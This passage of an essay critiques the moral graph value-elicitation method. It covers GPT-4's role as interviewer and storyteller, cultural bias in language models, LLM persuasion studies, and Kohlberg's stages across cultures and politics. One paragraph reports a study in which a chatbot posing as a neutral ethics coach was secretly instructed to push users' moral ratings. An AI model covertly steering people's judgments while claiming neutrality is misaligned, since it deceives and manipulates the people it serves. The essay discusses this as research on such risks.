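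*OpenAI x DFT* acknowledges in a footnote that some rules have no value beneath them, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. If someone thinks abortion is wrong simply because God forbids it, whatever else the chatbot finds replaces her answer.

The researchers used a separate prompt to score first answers for ideology on a scale from 1 to 5. This score did not determine who received a card. The prompt counts an answer as ideological if it echoes political slogans while ignoring the specifics of the question, makes strong normative judgments about other people's lives, or aims to persuade.

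The girl in the scenario asked what she should do. Anyone who gives her direct advice will be judging someone else's choice and will probably hope to persuade her. "It's your decision, and nobody should judge you" is also a moral position, but it would probably get a lower score. Under the prompt, a Quaker who told a slaveholder in 1780 to free his slaves would also have looked ideological. The paper's formal definition of ideology is narrower than the prompt and covers only statements that aim to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. The participant was advising one girl and mentioned no law or policy.

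### Can a card state a divine command?

In a morality of divine command, an act is wrong because God forbids it. The chatbot's instructions suggest asking what good thing a rule is there to enable, which favours one side of an old argument. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The chatbot's question fits the first view, in which the good comes before the command. Many Christians would accept that view. Thomas Aquinas, for example, taught that God's law directs people towards their own good. But a strict believer in divine command would need no reason for a rule beyond God's having commanded it.

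Even so, a card can hold more of this morality than "Religious Adherence" did. An interviewer who stayed closer to the participant's words might have written this:

- COMMANDMENTS that bear on the choice
- PASSAGES in the Bible that I would rather not apply to myself
- MOMENTS when fear for my own future is deciding for me
- LIVES that depend on what I do next

She could attend to each of these, and would surely count doing so as part of living well. The format therefore allows obedience as a practice. Much of what disappeared from her answer was lost because of how the chatbot interviewed her, which may reflect the language model's cultural leanings.

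This card still cannot convey the command's authority. On a list, a commandment is one consideration among several, but for her it settles the question. The philosopher Joseph Raz called reasons of this kind exclusionary. An order gives a soldier a reason to do something and also a reason not to act on his own view of whether it is a good idea. A commandment also binds people who find no meaning in it, since otherwise it would be of little use as a ban on killing.

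Edelman can reply that the ban on killing is a norm and should be handled separately from values. In his interview with The Jim Rutt Show, he distinguishes norms, which people feel everyone has to follow, from values, where a person would be glad to learn a wiser one. Edelman and colleagues propose separate ways of modelling norms, based on what a community practises, what helps people cooperate or what comes from a legitimate process. This separation is reasonable, though a believer thinks that God's command would bind her even if no community accepted it. The American trial also used only the part of the scheme that deals with values, on a question that she considers to be about killing.

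The 2023 design post warns against using the method for questions where one group must win and another lose. Whether abortion is such a question depends on what you think a fetus is. If it has a soul and can feel pain, as the participant believes, then the fetus loses very badly. The designers could answer that the trial covered only how ChatGPT should reply to the girl, not whether abortion is moral, but the participant plainly thought the reply depended on the morality of abortion.

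Secular moral claims change in the same way. *OpenAI x DFT* turns "Her body, her choice" into the thought that people have to live with the decisions they have made. A right over one's own body is a claim on other people, and the new version leaves that claim out. But the pro-choice side loses less. One pro-choice card from the trial has ChatGPT encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, which is close to what most pro-choice people originally wanted. The Christian participant wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion, but the participant's card doesn't include that instruction.

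### The critique of therapeutic culture

American sociologists were describing a move from obedience to personal growth long before chatbots existed. In *The Triumph of the Therapeutic* (1966), Philip Rieff argued that older cultures formed people by making demands on them in the name of a shared purpose, and that a sense of well-being was at most a by-product. A therapeutic culture understands a good life mainly in terms of emotional health and self-knowledge, so well-being becomes the aim, and people keep a faith if it helps them. The chatbot asked the participant whether reading the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed that it did. Rieff would have been suspicious of that question, because the religious believer he describes reads the Bible to find out what her values should be.

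The most famous example of this kind of religion comes from *Habits of the Heart* (1985), a study by Robert Bellah and four colleagues based on interviews with more than 200 Americans. A young nurse they call Sheila Larson said she believed in God but couldn't remember when she had last gone to church. She called her faith "Sheilaism" and described it as "just my own little voice". It meant loving herself, being gentle with herself and taking care of others. Bellah and his colleagues saw this as expressive individualism, the ideal that each person has an inner self to discover and should live by it. They worried that if everyone had a private religion, people would have no common language for what they owe one another.

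Bellah and colleagues also noticed that many of the people they interviewed were more committed to their spouses, churches and towns than they could explain. When asked why they cared, these people fell back on what felt right for them. Bellah and colleagues called this individualist vocabulary their "first language". Fewer people were at ease in the second language, which came from biblical and civic traditions. The Christian participant used this second language from the start, but the chatbot kept rephrasing what she said in individualist terms.

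Eva Illouz's *Saving the Modern Soul* (2008) traces how therapeutic language spread through American companies, marriages and popular media. She describes a typical life story in which someone suffers, gains insight into the suffering and becomes more fully themselves. The story of discipline and astronomy follows this pattern, since it starts with exhaustion and has a discovery about oneself in the middle. Illouz also argues that skill in talking about feelings is a social advantage, and that middle-class people have more of this skill. If she is right, a chatbot that asks about feelings will get richer cards from some participants than from others, whatever they believe.

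Christian Smith and Melinda Lundquist Denton's *Soul Searching* (2005) bears most directly on the vote. Drawing on 267 long interviews and a telephone survey of more than 3,000 American teenagers, they concluded that the most common religion among these teenagers, including many churchgoers, was "moralistic therapeutic deism". Its God wants people to be nice and feel good about themselves, and gets involved only when there is a problem to solve. The teenagers talked far more about being happy than about obeying God. Most were not rebelling against anyone, and Smith and Denton thought the teenagers had largely learned this outlook from their parents.

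Those teenagers were in their thirties when the American trial took place. An American crowd's preference for faith as personal growth over faith as adherence is therefore roughly what one would expect from Smith and Denton's findings, whether or not the preference is wise. This weakens the crowd's agreement as evidence but does not show the crowd was wrong. Sheila Larson had been trying to free herself from an oppressive family, and her private religion may have been an improvement for her. Illouz herself thought critics such as Rieff and Bellah were too quick to condemn therapeutic culture and too slow to ask what people got out of it.

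### Charles Taylor's defence of authenticity

Taylor, whose theory of values the method uses, took a more generous view of the same culture. In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, which began as lectures in 1991, he argued that being true to oneself is a serious moral ideal. He thought its critics were wrong to see only selfishness in it, and its enthusiasts were wrong to think that choosing something is enough to make it worthwhile.

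Taylor replies to the cheerleaders that nobody can make something important just by deciding it is. A man may be the only person alive with exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, but he can't build an identity on that. Choices matter against a background of things that are important whether or not anyone chooses them, such as God, nature, history or the needs of other people. We also learn what matters by talking with others, so someone who shut all of this out would have little left to be true to.

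He then distinguishes how people hold an ideal from the ideal's content. In modern societies, I have to make sense of a faith for myself, so the way I hold it has to be my own. That doesn't mean its content has to be about me. A person can find herself in serving God or in a political cause.

The title "Faith-anchored Personal Growth" could fall on either side of this distinction. The girl may grow by taking in the demands of her faith, or the faith may be there to help her grow, in which case she can set aside any part of it that doesn't. Taylor would defend the first reading and criticise the second.

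Taylor thinks that people evaluate their desires against standards that don't depend on those desires, and on this theory the participant did rather well. She had wanted an abortion when she thought she was pregnant, and she later judged that wish by a standard she had not made up. A chatbot that followed Taylor closely would have asked her more about that standard and less about her fear.

### Did the participants lose anything they cared about?

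The researchers can point out that participants did not complain. The researchers also found no correlation between how ideological people's first answers were and how well they later felt their values had been represented. This is good evidence that people with strong convictions did not feel tricked, but nearly everyone gave a high rating, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. A person can also truthfully say that a card expresses what she cares about when it expresses only half of it. The woman in the transcript said yes, then no, then yes with a condition, and a five-point scale would have reduced those answers to one number.

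Christians can also object that the sociologists' contrast between faith and inwardness is too crude. Isaiah complains of people who honour God with their lips while their hearts are far from him. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus extends the commandment against murder to anger. Evangelical Protestants often speak of a personal relationship with Jesus, and Muslims hold that acts of worship depend on intention. Someone who used to follow rules out of fear and now follows them out of love has grown by the standards of her own religion, and "Faith-anchored Personal Growth" might be a clumsy name for that kind of growth.

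This is a strong reply, and it may explain why believers would vote for the arrow. But these traditions usually teach that the heart must obey too. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council described conscience as the place where people discover a law they did not give themselves. A card that tells ChatGPT to respect someone's conscience leaves out that the conscience could be wrong, which was the main lesson the participant drew from her own life.

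There is also a good practical argument for the winning card as a policy for a public chatbot. ChatGPT talks to people of every religion and none, and many Christians would rather it didn't act as anyone's pastor. It could not favour Christianity, as the participant wanted, without being unfair to everyone else. But this argument is about fairness between strangers, and a voter could accept it without thinking that the story's narrator had become wiser.

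### A fixed structure with open content

Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to grammar and to a type system, the part of a programming language that rejects code of the wrong form. Both comparisons are meant to explain how a fixed structure can leave the content of values open, but the second is more revealing because a type system's purpose is to reject things.

Jim Rutt asked Edelman how he could be sure that the designers' own values weren't hidden in such a system. Edelman suggested testing whether it can express values that people already hold and whether it rejects things that aren't values, such as "purple flamingos". It's a sensible test, and by his account the format passes. His examples include different styles of honesty. "Thou shalt not kill" is a harder case than "purple flamingos", because the format excludes it as a command and the participant thought it was the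 most important thing she had to say.

The claim that the format leaves content open holds for many disagreements. People can write cards for discipline or curiosity, and for Catholic prayer or Buddhist meditation, without the format favouring one over the other. The claim fails when people disagree about whether morality means living well by one's own judgment. In Taylor's terms, the format fixes the manner and leaves the content open, but some moralities also prescribe the manner. According to these moralities, a humble person accepts instruction before she understands it, and her own sense of what makes life meaningful is one of the things that need correcting.

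Edelman and colleagues nearly concede the point when they criticise rival methods. They write in a footnote that any way of asking people for their preferences embeds assumptions about what is worth caring about, and that researchers should admit this openly. The same is true of an interview about values. A simple check would be to ask participants, before the chatbot's first question, to write down the one thing their card must not leave out, and then count how often the finished card includes it.

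## The language model as interviewer and storyteller

GPT-4 did six jobs in the American trial, including the interviews. Klingefjord and colleagues name GPT-4 for the interviews and the stories. For the other four jobs they mention only "a prompt" or "an LLM", presumably also meaning GPT-4. The last column of the table shows how much control participants had over each result, according to the published description.

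| Job | What GPT-4 produced | What participants could change |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | Questions, and summaries of the answers | Their own answers |
| Writing cards | A title, a short summary and a list | Any of the wording, before accepting the card |
| Merging cards | A judgment that two cards express one value | Nothing, but they could say how well the merged card fitted |
| Naming contexts | A phrase such as "when motivation is an issue" | Nothing |
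| Pairing values | Groups of cards that might be less wise and wiser versions of each other | Nothing |
| Writing stories | A first-person account of someone who changed | Nothing, but they voted on the change |

Participants had the most control at the start. The Christian participant argued with the chatbot about her card for several messages, but she could not propose a comparison between self-concern and obedience or write a story about it. GPT-4 made the choices that determined each arrow's direction, and participants could only accept or reject the result.

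Merging cards also had a large effect, because anyone whose draft matched an earlier card saw that card instead. About 485 people got a card, and the finished graph had 85 values. If each person produced one card, roughly 400 of them received wording that GPT-4 had first written for someone else.

Since nearly all participants felt that the merged card represented them well, many of these values may really be shared. But people tend to accept flattering descriptions of themselves. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what he said were individual personality profiles. They rated the profiles as very accurate, although every student had received the same one. Values cards are more specific than Forer's profiles, so the comparison is limited.

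### How GPT-4 wrote the astronomy story

GPT-4 wrote each transition story by answering a fixed series of questions and then turning the answers into a short account. For the arrow from discipline to curiosity, it first answered that both values were "really about" a sense of achievement and personal growth. The next question was "What was clarified about the first value?" GPT-4 answered that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone. It then explained how individual lines on the discipline card had changed. For example, strategies for instilling discipline became a way of guiding people towards their passions.

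The question about what was clarified assumes that something was, and no other question in the series lets GPT-4 say that the narrator merely swapped one interest for another. The pairing step should screen out such cases, but GPT-4 makes that selection too, and once a pair has passed, every later question adds to the case for the change. Klingefjord and colleagues say openly that they "craft the stories to imply" a gain in wisdom.

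GPT-4 added ideas to the story that were not on the two cards. The discipline card mentions a sense of achievement, but neither card mentions personal growth. GPT-4 introduced it in its first answer, and by the end of the story it is part of what the narrator has gained. The narrator feels "exhausted and uninspired" only in the finished story, and neither the discipline card nor the earlier answers describe discipline as tiring. GPT-4 treats curiosity more kindly, since the narrator's eyes light up at the talk of astronomy, an image from the curiosity card.

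A participant who read this story was judging someone who had been miserable and was now happy. Most people would call that an improvement whatever the values were. GPT-4 also added the talk of growth, which is typical of therapeutic culture and wasn't on the cards. One story can't show how often this happened, but someone could count the other stories in the team's published data that include talk of growth found on neither card.

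Klingefjord and colleagues write that more work is needed to find out how far participants "can be swayed one way or another by a convincing story". They also see the stories as a strength. In deliberative democracy, people hear one another's reasons before they vote, and a story gives voters a reason to consider. After the trial, 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, although the stories they had read were GPT-4's guesses at why somebody might change.

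The designers hope to extend this step so that a superintelligent AI could one day propose new arrows for humans to check. They cite the votes on stories as evidence that people can assess a claimed gain in wisdom, but they would also need evidence that people reject bad stories. The trial provides little, since the team dropped hardly any arrows over their direction and doesn't report deliberately including any stories that ran the wrong way.

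### Do language models lean towards American values?

If GPT-4 has learned an American idea of maturity, its stories may repeat it. Several teams have tested models for this kind of cultural bias by giving them the same questionnaires that researchers give to people.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten American models, including GPT-4, and ten Chinese models a moral-foundations questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce can be justified. They compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people, and all 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, and the effect of a model's origin was only about a tenth the size of the overall lean. Asking in Chinese, or telling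 the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean a little.

One of the questions that contributed most to this lean was about corporal punishment, which the Chinese respondents found more justifiable than the Americans or the models did. A parent who accepts smacking won't necessarily prefer the discipline card, which is about role models and achievement. Still, the result is a reason to examine how a model portrays strictness.

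The moral-foundations results are harder to interpret because the average Chinese answers to that questionnaire were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Resembling Americans on it is therefore not purely a sign of American culture, although the models resembled Americans much more strongly than the Chinese participants did.

Asking a model questions in the local language also does not make its answers match local opinion. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked gpt-4o-mini 13 questions from two international surveys, in the languages that the surveys had used in each country. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. The answers varied with the language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European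 countries.

On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered around those typical of Western countries. Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about how these answers compare with views outside the West. At one point they describe the model as more restrictive than people there, but Western publics are more accepting of these things, so the model's answers should be more permissive. The model's answers on other topics showed no Western pattern. It rated bribery and cheating on taxes as less justifiable than people do almost everywhere, and its answers about political violence varied more between countries than people's answers do.

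Some models seem to give similar answers for every culture rather than distinctly American ones. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told six freely downloadable models which country or culture to answer for and compared the results with data from people in 19 cultural contexts. Mistral 7B's answers differed detectably between cultures on only 2 of 36 questions, compared with 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larger models weren't consistently better, and all of them matched Japanese answers poorly. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) likewise found that models described different countries similarly, placing them near the middle of almost every scale. A model with this weakness might write narrators with no recognisable cultural background.

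Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, give a reason to distrust all such measurements. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models and made changes that should not matter, such as reversing the order of the answers. The models' answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. The model favoured some of the 11 countries when they made it choose, but said it had no preference every time they allowed that answer.

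Despite this criticism, the lean that Haslett and colleagues found in questionnaire answers is probably real. Random sensitivity to wording should push some models towards China and others towards the United States, but all 20 leaned towards the United States. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the causes include the large share of English text online and training that stresses harmlessness, since Americans rated statements about avoiding harm higher than Chinese people did.

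Whether the lean carries over into stories is much less clear. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that kept a moral conflict the same while varying how the narrator told it and how the researchers asked for a verdict. In many cases, the way they asked determined whether the model blamed the narrator. So a model that defends strict parents in a questionnaire could still write a story in which strictness wears someone out.

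Models may also have learned more about other cultures than their own answers suggest. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* compared models' ratings of moral issues in particular countries with local survey results, and newer models such as GPT-4o matched the surveys much better than most older ones. A model could be able to predict what Nigerians think of abortion and still write an American story if nobody mentions Nigeria. Naming the readers' country in the prompt might help, but Khan and colleagues had little success with this kind of steering. Even with their best prompts, models' answers differed from people's by almost twice as much, on average, as countries' answers differed from one another.

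### Can a chatbot change someone's moral judgment?

GPT-4 could bias a moral graph without changing anybody's mind. If it often writes stories in which people leave duty for self-expression and rarely writes the reverse, a crowd that would have accepted both kinds of story will produce arrows mostly in one direction. A story could also persuade people who would otherwise have rejected it.

Chatbots can persuade people about morality. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two advisers from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued for whatever produced the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the advisers a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

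Each adviser moved people towards its own principle. Immediately after the conversations, the groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in the weight they gave to rules and by about 1.0 in the weight they gave to outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps were still about 0.5 and 0.7. Because both advisers succeeded, success can't be a sign that the advice was right.

The effects may extend beyond the subject of the conversation. In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues asked participants about 11 proposed policies that the advisers had not discussed. They estimate that the rule-based adviser made people more attached to moral rules, which lowered support for nearly all the policies, including one on abortion freedom. They found no such effect for the outcome-based adviser. These estimates rely on causal assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than the shift in people's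 answers to the dilemmas.

An adviser can also steer people while appearing neutral. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", but also to secretly raise a participant's rating of an immoral event if it was below 5 on a nine-point scale and lower it if it was above 5. GPT-4 had no such instructions in the American trial, but the example shows why participants' satisfaction with a friendly conversation is poor evidence that it didn't change their values.

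Short texts can also change moral judgments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged two versions of the trolley problem, then read a model's argument against their answer. About 32% reversed their judgment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and about 37% reversed their judgment about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. The argument may not be essential, since *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice on sacrificing one person to save five influenced people even when it came without a reason.

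None of these experiments reproduces the trial. Lyu and colleagues' first group averaged about 49 exchanges each with an adviser arguing for a principle, while participants in the trial read three short stories. People in the experiments also gave their own moral judgments, whereas those in the trial said whether a fictional stranger had become wiser. It is easy to be generous to a stranger, so a yes may be easier to get than a real change of mind, but nobody has measured this.

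The interview raises a separate worry, because GPT-4 put people's answers into its own words. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style and changed what they wrote about. The trial interviews left even more of the wording to GPT-4, which drafted the whole card before the participant approved or corrected it.

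### Telling the story in reverse

A direct test of the transition stories would be to write each one in both directions. Some participants would read how a narrator moved from discipline to curiosity, and others would read about the opposite change. The reversed story might go like this:

> I used to think curiosity was all I needed. I read about black holes one week and Roman roads the next, and dropped each subject when it got difficult. I felt scattered and had nothing to show for it. Then a friend who was building a telescope asked me to help grind the mirror. It was slow, dull work and I wanted to quit most evenings, but I had promised to be there. Months later we pointed the telescope at Saturn and I saw the rings. Discipline had given me something my curiosity never could.

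Suppose that a share p of the crowd thinks curiosity is wiser and says yes only to the original story, while a share q thinks discipline is wiser and says yes only to the reversed one. A share s says yes to whichever story it reads, and the remaining share n says yes to neither. The proportions saying yes to the original story (F) and to the reversed story (R) are then

F = p + s and R = q + s, so F − R = p − q

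Subtracting one result from the other removes the people who would accept either story. The table applies this to three invented crowds.

| Crowd | Curiosity wiser (p) | Discipline wiser (q) | Yes to either (s) | Yes to neither (n) | Yes to original (F) | Yes to reversed (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| B | 15% | 10% | 65% | 10% | 80% | 75% |
| C | 15% | 25% | 55% | 5% | 70% | 80% |

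If GPT-4 wrote only the original story, all three crowds would give it a clear majority, and the team would draw the same arrow for each. Crowd A does favour curiosity. In crowd B, the arrow's direction depends almost entirely on which story GPT-4 wrote, and in crowd C, the arrow points away from the value that more people consider wiser.

Researchers can set a lower limit on s, the share of people who would accept whichever story they were shown, without showing anyone both. That share must be at least F + R − 1, which is 55% for crowd B.

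People can accept both stories without being gullible. Someone worn out by routine may need more curiosity, and someone who never finishes anything may need more discipline, so both narrators could have become wiser. But then neither value is wiser in general "when motivation is an issue". The designers would need a narrower context for each story, and they would have learned from the test how those contexts differ.

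Reversed stories would also help to explain why the American graph has only one small loop. A loop needs arrows that lead back to its starting point, and these can't exist unless the software offers voters stories in that direction. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often it offered such stories. If it seldom did, the scarcity of loops is weak evidence that people agreed.

The test would not be expensive. As in a comparison between parties, about 80 readers for each version would be enough to detect a fairly large gap. Ten pairs of values would need 1,600 votes, or about 530 people reading three stories each, close to the size of the original trial. Some people should see the cards without a story, to show what the stories add. Researchers should also ask some participants again later, because moral answers can change without persuasion. For this reason, *On The Stability of Moral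 Preferences* (2024) describes asking the same people ten times in two weeks which patient should get a kidney.

Both stories need equal care, or the test will only show which is better written. Researchers could run GPT-4's series of questions with the cards swapped and have readers who don't know the test's purpose rate both stories for vividness and believability. If the stories in one direction consistently rate higher, that would be evidence that GPT-4 leans that way. The researchers could then edit the weaker story until the ratings match.

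Researchers could use real people's accounts instead of stories written by GPT-4, as the designers suggest, but the choice of accounts would still matter. They would need accounts of people who left strict churches and of people who joined them, because either set alone would favour one direction of change. They would also have to avoid using a model to edit the accounts, given what happened to the Indian participants' writing.

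Replacing GPT-4 with another model would be easier than using human writers, but it may show less. A Chinese model can also lean towards American values, and prompting in another language doesn't reliably bring in the views of the people who speak it. If several models all wrote that curiosity is wiser, they might have learned it from the same English text. A better comparison would use human writers from several countries. Each could receive the discipline and curiosity cards and write about a change from one to the other, in whichever direction they found more convincing. If GPT-4 and the American writers mostly ended with curiosity and writers elsewhere mostly ended with discipline, the direction would differ between cultures before anyone had voted.

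## Kohlberg's stages of moral development outside the West and among conservatives

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, argued from the late 1950s until his death in 1987 that moral reasoning develops in the same direction everywhere. He described six stages and claimed that the later ones are morally better. Other psychologists tested his theory in dozens of countries and compared conservatives with liberals. The moral graph has had only one trial, in the United States.

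Kohlberg wanted to defeat moral relativism. Crain (1985) recounts in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* that Kohlberg worked as a young man on a ship that carried refugees from Europe to Israel. Kohlberg later worried that relativism would let a Nazi officer defend himself by saying he had followed his group's norms. He based his model on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that children build increasingly complex and useful ways of thinking in a fixed order (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014).

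### Heinz and the stolen drug

Kohlberg began by asking 72 boys in Chicago about moral dilemmas. In the most famous one, a man called Heinz has a wife dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to sell it more cheaply or let him pay later. Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

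Kohlberg cared more about the boys' reasons than about whether they said yes or no. The answers in this table illustrate the reasoning at each stage.

| Stage | What the reasoning relies on | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment and obedience | He shouldn't steal, because he'd go to prison. |
| 2 | Self-interest and exchange | He should steal if he wants to keep his wife, and he can pay the druggist back. |
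| 3 | Being good to the people close to you | A loving husband would steal it. |
| 4 | Law and social order | He shouldn't steal, because nobody would be safe if everyone broke the law for good reasons. |
| 5 | Rights, and laws that people can revise | Her right to live outweighs the druggist's right to his property. |
| 6 | Principles that anyone could accept from anyone else's position | He should steal it, even for a stranger. |

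Kohlberg called Stages 1 and 2 preconventional, Stages 3 and 4 conventional, and Stages 5 and 6 postconventional. Scorers matched each reason to examples in a manual, then worked out what percentage of a person's reasoning belonged to each stage. The overall score is

score = Σ (stage number × percentage of reasoning at that stage)

Someone whose reasoning is 60% Stage 3 and 40% Stage 4 scores 3 × 60 + 4 × 40 = 340. Scores run from 100 to 500 because the final manual leaves out Stage 6, which none of the Chicago boys had reached even as adults.

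Kohlberg gave several arguments that later stages are better. One was that each stage can settle conflicts that the previous stage can't. At Stage 3, a loving husband would steal the drug, but a good friend of the druggist would stop him, and nothing at that stage decides between them. Stage 4 appeals to the law, but it provides no way to decide what to do when the law itself is unfair.

At Stage 6, people play what Kohlberg called "moral musical chairs". Everyone in the dilemma imagines being in everyone else's position and gives up any claim they couldn't defend from there. The druggist has to give up his claim to the drug, because he wouldn't accept it if he were the dying woman. She can keep hers, because if she were the druggist she would lose only money. Kohlberg took this idea from John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they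 didn't know their place in it.

Another argument for the later stages relies on something very close to a crowd judgment. In a 1973 study by the psychologist James Rest, people rated moral arguments written to represent different stages. They tended to prefer the most advanced arguments they could understand, even when their own explanations were less advanced. If people who understand both an earlier-stage and a later-stage argument prefer the later one, that is a reason to think it is better. The reason for trusting an arrow in the moral graph is roughly the same, but participants in the American trial didn't have to show that they understood the value they voted against.

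### The stages in 27 countries

In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found the first four stages almost everywhere that researchers had interviewed people across a suitable age range. In studies that followed the same people over time, participants rarely skipped a stage or went backwards. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, also concluded that the requirements for a strict sequence of stages hold across cultures.

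Stage 5 was rare in every population, including Americans, but it appeared in nearly all the urban and middle-class groups in Snarey's review and in none of the traditional village or tribal groups. Snarey concluded that the important divide was between village and city rather than between the West and everywhere else.

This affects any attempt to repeat the American trial abroad, because a company that recruits people online in Lagos or Delhi will mostly find educated city-dwellers who are comfortable writing to a chatbot. If they drew the same arrows as Americans, that would be good evidence that educated urban people agree across countries, but little evidence of whether Nigerian farmers would agree with them.

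In 2007, Gibbs and colleagues reviewed another 75 studies from 23 countries. These studies used a short questionnaire that asks why it matters to keep promises, tell the truth, save lives or obey the law, without posing any dilemmas. Again, people in very different societies moved from reasons about punishment and exchange towards reasons about relationships and society. But the questionnaire stops at Stage 4 because Gibbs regards Stages 3 and 4 as already mature. The review therefore strengthens the case for the lower stages but doesn't test the top ones.

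Carolyn Edwards, who did research in Kenya in 1972 and 1973, came to favour the explanation that villagers do not reach Stage 5 because the upper stages suit the way complex societies settle disputes. People who live among strangers need laws, and eventually a way to criticise those laws. A wise elder who settles a quarrel between two families that will be neighbours for life may have no use for Stage 5. This explanation is less flattering to city-dwellers than another suggestion Edwards describes, that the human species climbed the same scale as its societies advanced.

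Scorers using the manual may also have missed some of the best reasoning it was meant to identify. Snarey described a member of an Israeli kibbutz who said the community should control the medicine and give it to everyone who needed it. Village leaders in Papua New Guinea said that if nobody had helped Heinz, the whole community had caused the theft. These respondents questioned the dilemma's assumption that saving the woman is Heinz's problem alone. The manual's examples came mainly from the Chicago interviews, so scorers had little to match such answers with and could easily score them too low.

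### Conservatives who answered as radicals

Interviews take a long time to score, so in the 1970s Rest devised a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. People read six dilemmas and judge how important 12 considerations are to each, such as whether a community's laws will be upheld. The usual score, P, is the percentage of total importance they give to Stage 5 and 6 considerations.

Conservatives tend to score lower than liberals on the test. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, cite 37 statistically significant associations between the test and liberal attitudes, usually with correlations of 0.40 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.50 means that political attitudes and scores share a quarter of their variation (0.50² = 0.25). *Moral judgement and human values* (1988) reports that people who prefer Stage 5 and 6 reasoning attach more importance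 to being broadminded and less to being obedient. Liberals answer the child-rearing questions in a similar way.

According to Kohlberg's theory, conservatives with low scores have not yet developed the later kinds of reasoning. In 1983, Emler, Renwick and Malone tested another explanation by asking British students to take the test twice, once as themselves and once as an extreme conservative or a radical would. Conservative students scored higher when they answered as a radical. Emler and his colleagues concluded that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing".

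The result was awkward for Kohlberg because if conservatives can raise their scores by pretending to be radicals, their usual scores don't show the limit of what they understand. By comparison, people can fail an eye test on purpose, but they can't pass one by pretending to see well. Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, gave a similar task to 75 politically active young adults in a different political culture and also took the results to support Emler.

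Barnett, Evens and Rest replied in 1995 that people who impersonate a radical are reporting what they think radicals believe, and are no longer making their own moral judgments. Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, agree that new instructions can change people's scores but deny that this is direct evidence about the test's validity.

They have a point, since the test was never meant to measure impersonations. But the students' stereotypes are still informative, because if conservatives recognise a Stage 5 consideration as something a radical would choose, some may avoid it for that reason.

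Other researchers asked people to aim for a high score but did not mention politics. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau told Chinese junior high school students to answer like someone with high principles of justice, and they could not raise their scores. This supports the view that the test measures understanding, at least among young teenagers.

*The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* (Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004) describes an experiment on American accounting students that Fisher and Sweeney published in 2001. Among 221 students, liberals had higher P scores than conservatives under the usual instructions. Others were asked to identify the statements meant to represent the highest level of moral judgment. Conservatives in this group scored higher than those given the usual instructions, liberals scored somewhat lower, and the gap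 disappeared. The conservatives had apparently understood the Stage 5 considerations but preferred others.

Bernardi and colleagues object that Fisher and Sweeney counted three points of a seven-point scale as liberal, three as conservative and only the middle one as moderate. They repeated the earlier impersonation experiment with 115 students and a nine-point scale divided evenly among the three outlooks, and did not reproduce the result. But splitting the students by three political outlooks and two roles left fewer than 20 in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that understanding limits the scores of young teenagers, while preference explains much of the difference between educated adults.

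Emler later gave up part of his claim. Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James (1998) concluded that a preference for Stage 4 reasoning reflects political identity, but that Stage 5 reasoning may be unrelated to politics. In one of their studies, moral reasoning scores and political attitudes were highly correlated when the researchers drew attention to participants' political identity, but not when they drew attention to personal identity.

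This may help explain why Republicans and Democrats agreed so often in the American trial. The chatbot asked about personal experiences, which probably made people think of themselves less as members of a party. The designers would call that a success, but people who agree when they think about their own lives may disagree when they think of themselves as party members again, and they will use the finished model in both states of mind.

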